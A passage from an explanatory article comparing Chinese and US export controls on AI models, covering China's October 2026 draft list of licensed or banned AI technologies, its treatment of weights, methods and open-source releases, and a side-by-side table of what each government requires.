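Patent law is unusual because publishing a method in a patent lets its owner restrict who uses it. Google obtained a US patent on the transformer's attention-based design in 2019. In principle, a patent holder can sue others who use the invention without permission, even if textbooks describe it. Google is not publicly known to have sued anyone over this patent, and a US patent does not restrain a laboratory in Beijing or a criminal with a downloaded model.

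### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, reports that the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

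The part on large models covers any model that meets one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a "global leading level" of capability. The last test, which may turn out to be the most important, includes models in the world's top ten on overall performance, specialised skills, number of uses, safety, training efficiency or other measures. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree and that officials would not have to rely on any particular one. DeepSeek's models have fewer than 2 trillion parameters and fall below the compute threshold, but one that ranked tenth in the world for training efficiency would still need a licence.

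For these models, a company would need a licence to export the weights, important copies of the model saved during training, the source code, the architecture's design, and techniques for training the model better or running it faster. Unlike 4E091, which covered only weights, the new rule also covers methods. A Chinese company could break it just by sending a foreign partner its unpublished attention design.

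The draft would also bar companies from exporting models trained on what China calls core data, and require a licence to export models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The exceptions include models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if they meet several other conditions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that a company could need a licence to export the weights even if the data never leaves China.

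Technology that is already public, whether through open-source release, academic papers or some other route, is exempt from China's export controls, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Under the proposed expansion of those controls, foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and websites without a licence. Installing a covered model on a server abroad would count as an export, but a company that used its own foreign servers could qualify for an automatic licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

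How the controls apply when a company first publishes new weights is less clear. The weights are not public until then, and afterwards anyone abroad can download them. The commerce ministry promised to license open-source technology automatically, as soon as a company files, which suggests that it regards a first release as an export. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that the practical meaning of this process was unclear (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The licence is a small burden on companies as long as officials grant it automatically, but it gives officials a record of every release and a procedure that they could later make stricter.

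The same doubt applies to papers, because if a method becomes exempt only after publication, a laboratory might need permission to publish a report like DeepSeek's on V4, at least for a model that met one of the tests. The ministry has not said so, and it presents the controls as narrow. Such a requirement would be closer to Andreessen's story than anything in current American law.

### After the consultation

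The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. No final version had appeared by early December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as a proposal. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports that they have begun but not finished. This requirement lasts until the final list takes effect. Registration is not a licence, and it applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it to foreign users or comes under foreign control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. The registration form also covers exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

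Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warned that the list of technologies and the activities companies must register were still unsettled. Even so, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had already become more cautious about what they released.

### Where the two governments draw the line

The United States and China both leave published knowledge unrestricted. They differ over unpublished knowledge and over who may use a model that stays on its owner's servers.

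| What a company wants to do | United States, December 2026 | China, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the attention formula abroad | No licence | No licence |
| Share an unpublished training method with a foreign partner | Usually no licence, though BIS can require one of a particular company | Licence, if the method belongs to a covered model |
| Send closed weights abroad | Usually no licence since BIS dropped 4E091, with the same exception | Licence, if the model is covered |
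| Publish new weights | No licence | Probably an automatic licence, if the model is covered |
| Let foreigners use a hosted model | No licence, but BIS required one for two models in June 2026 | No licence |

The two governments treated hosted models differently, which fits what each wanted to protect. ChinaTalk reads the Chinese controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and a foreigner who uses a model through a website gets little of that. Lutnick worried about what foreigners could do with Mythos 5's answers, and keeping the weights in California didn't address that concern.

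The American approach leaves a gap for open-weight models. In June Anthropic needed a licence to let a foreigner ask Fable 5 a question, while another American company could publish the weights of an equally capable model without one. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the administration's later, voluntary review of new frontier models also exempts open-weight models from American companies. Open models lagged behind Mythos 5 at hacking, so the gap may have mattered little in practice, but it will matter more if an American company publishes a model of that strength.

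An exemption for published knowledge also gives developers a reason to publish. ChinaTalk pointed out that Chinese companies could avoid the new licences by releasing large models before the final rules take effect. An American developer could likewise have avoided 4E091 by posting its weights online. Few would give away an expensive model just to avoid paperwork, but a company that was already undecided might release it sooner, and no later rule could undo the release.
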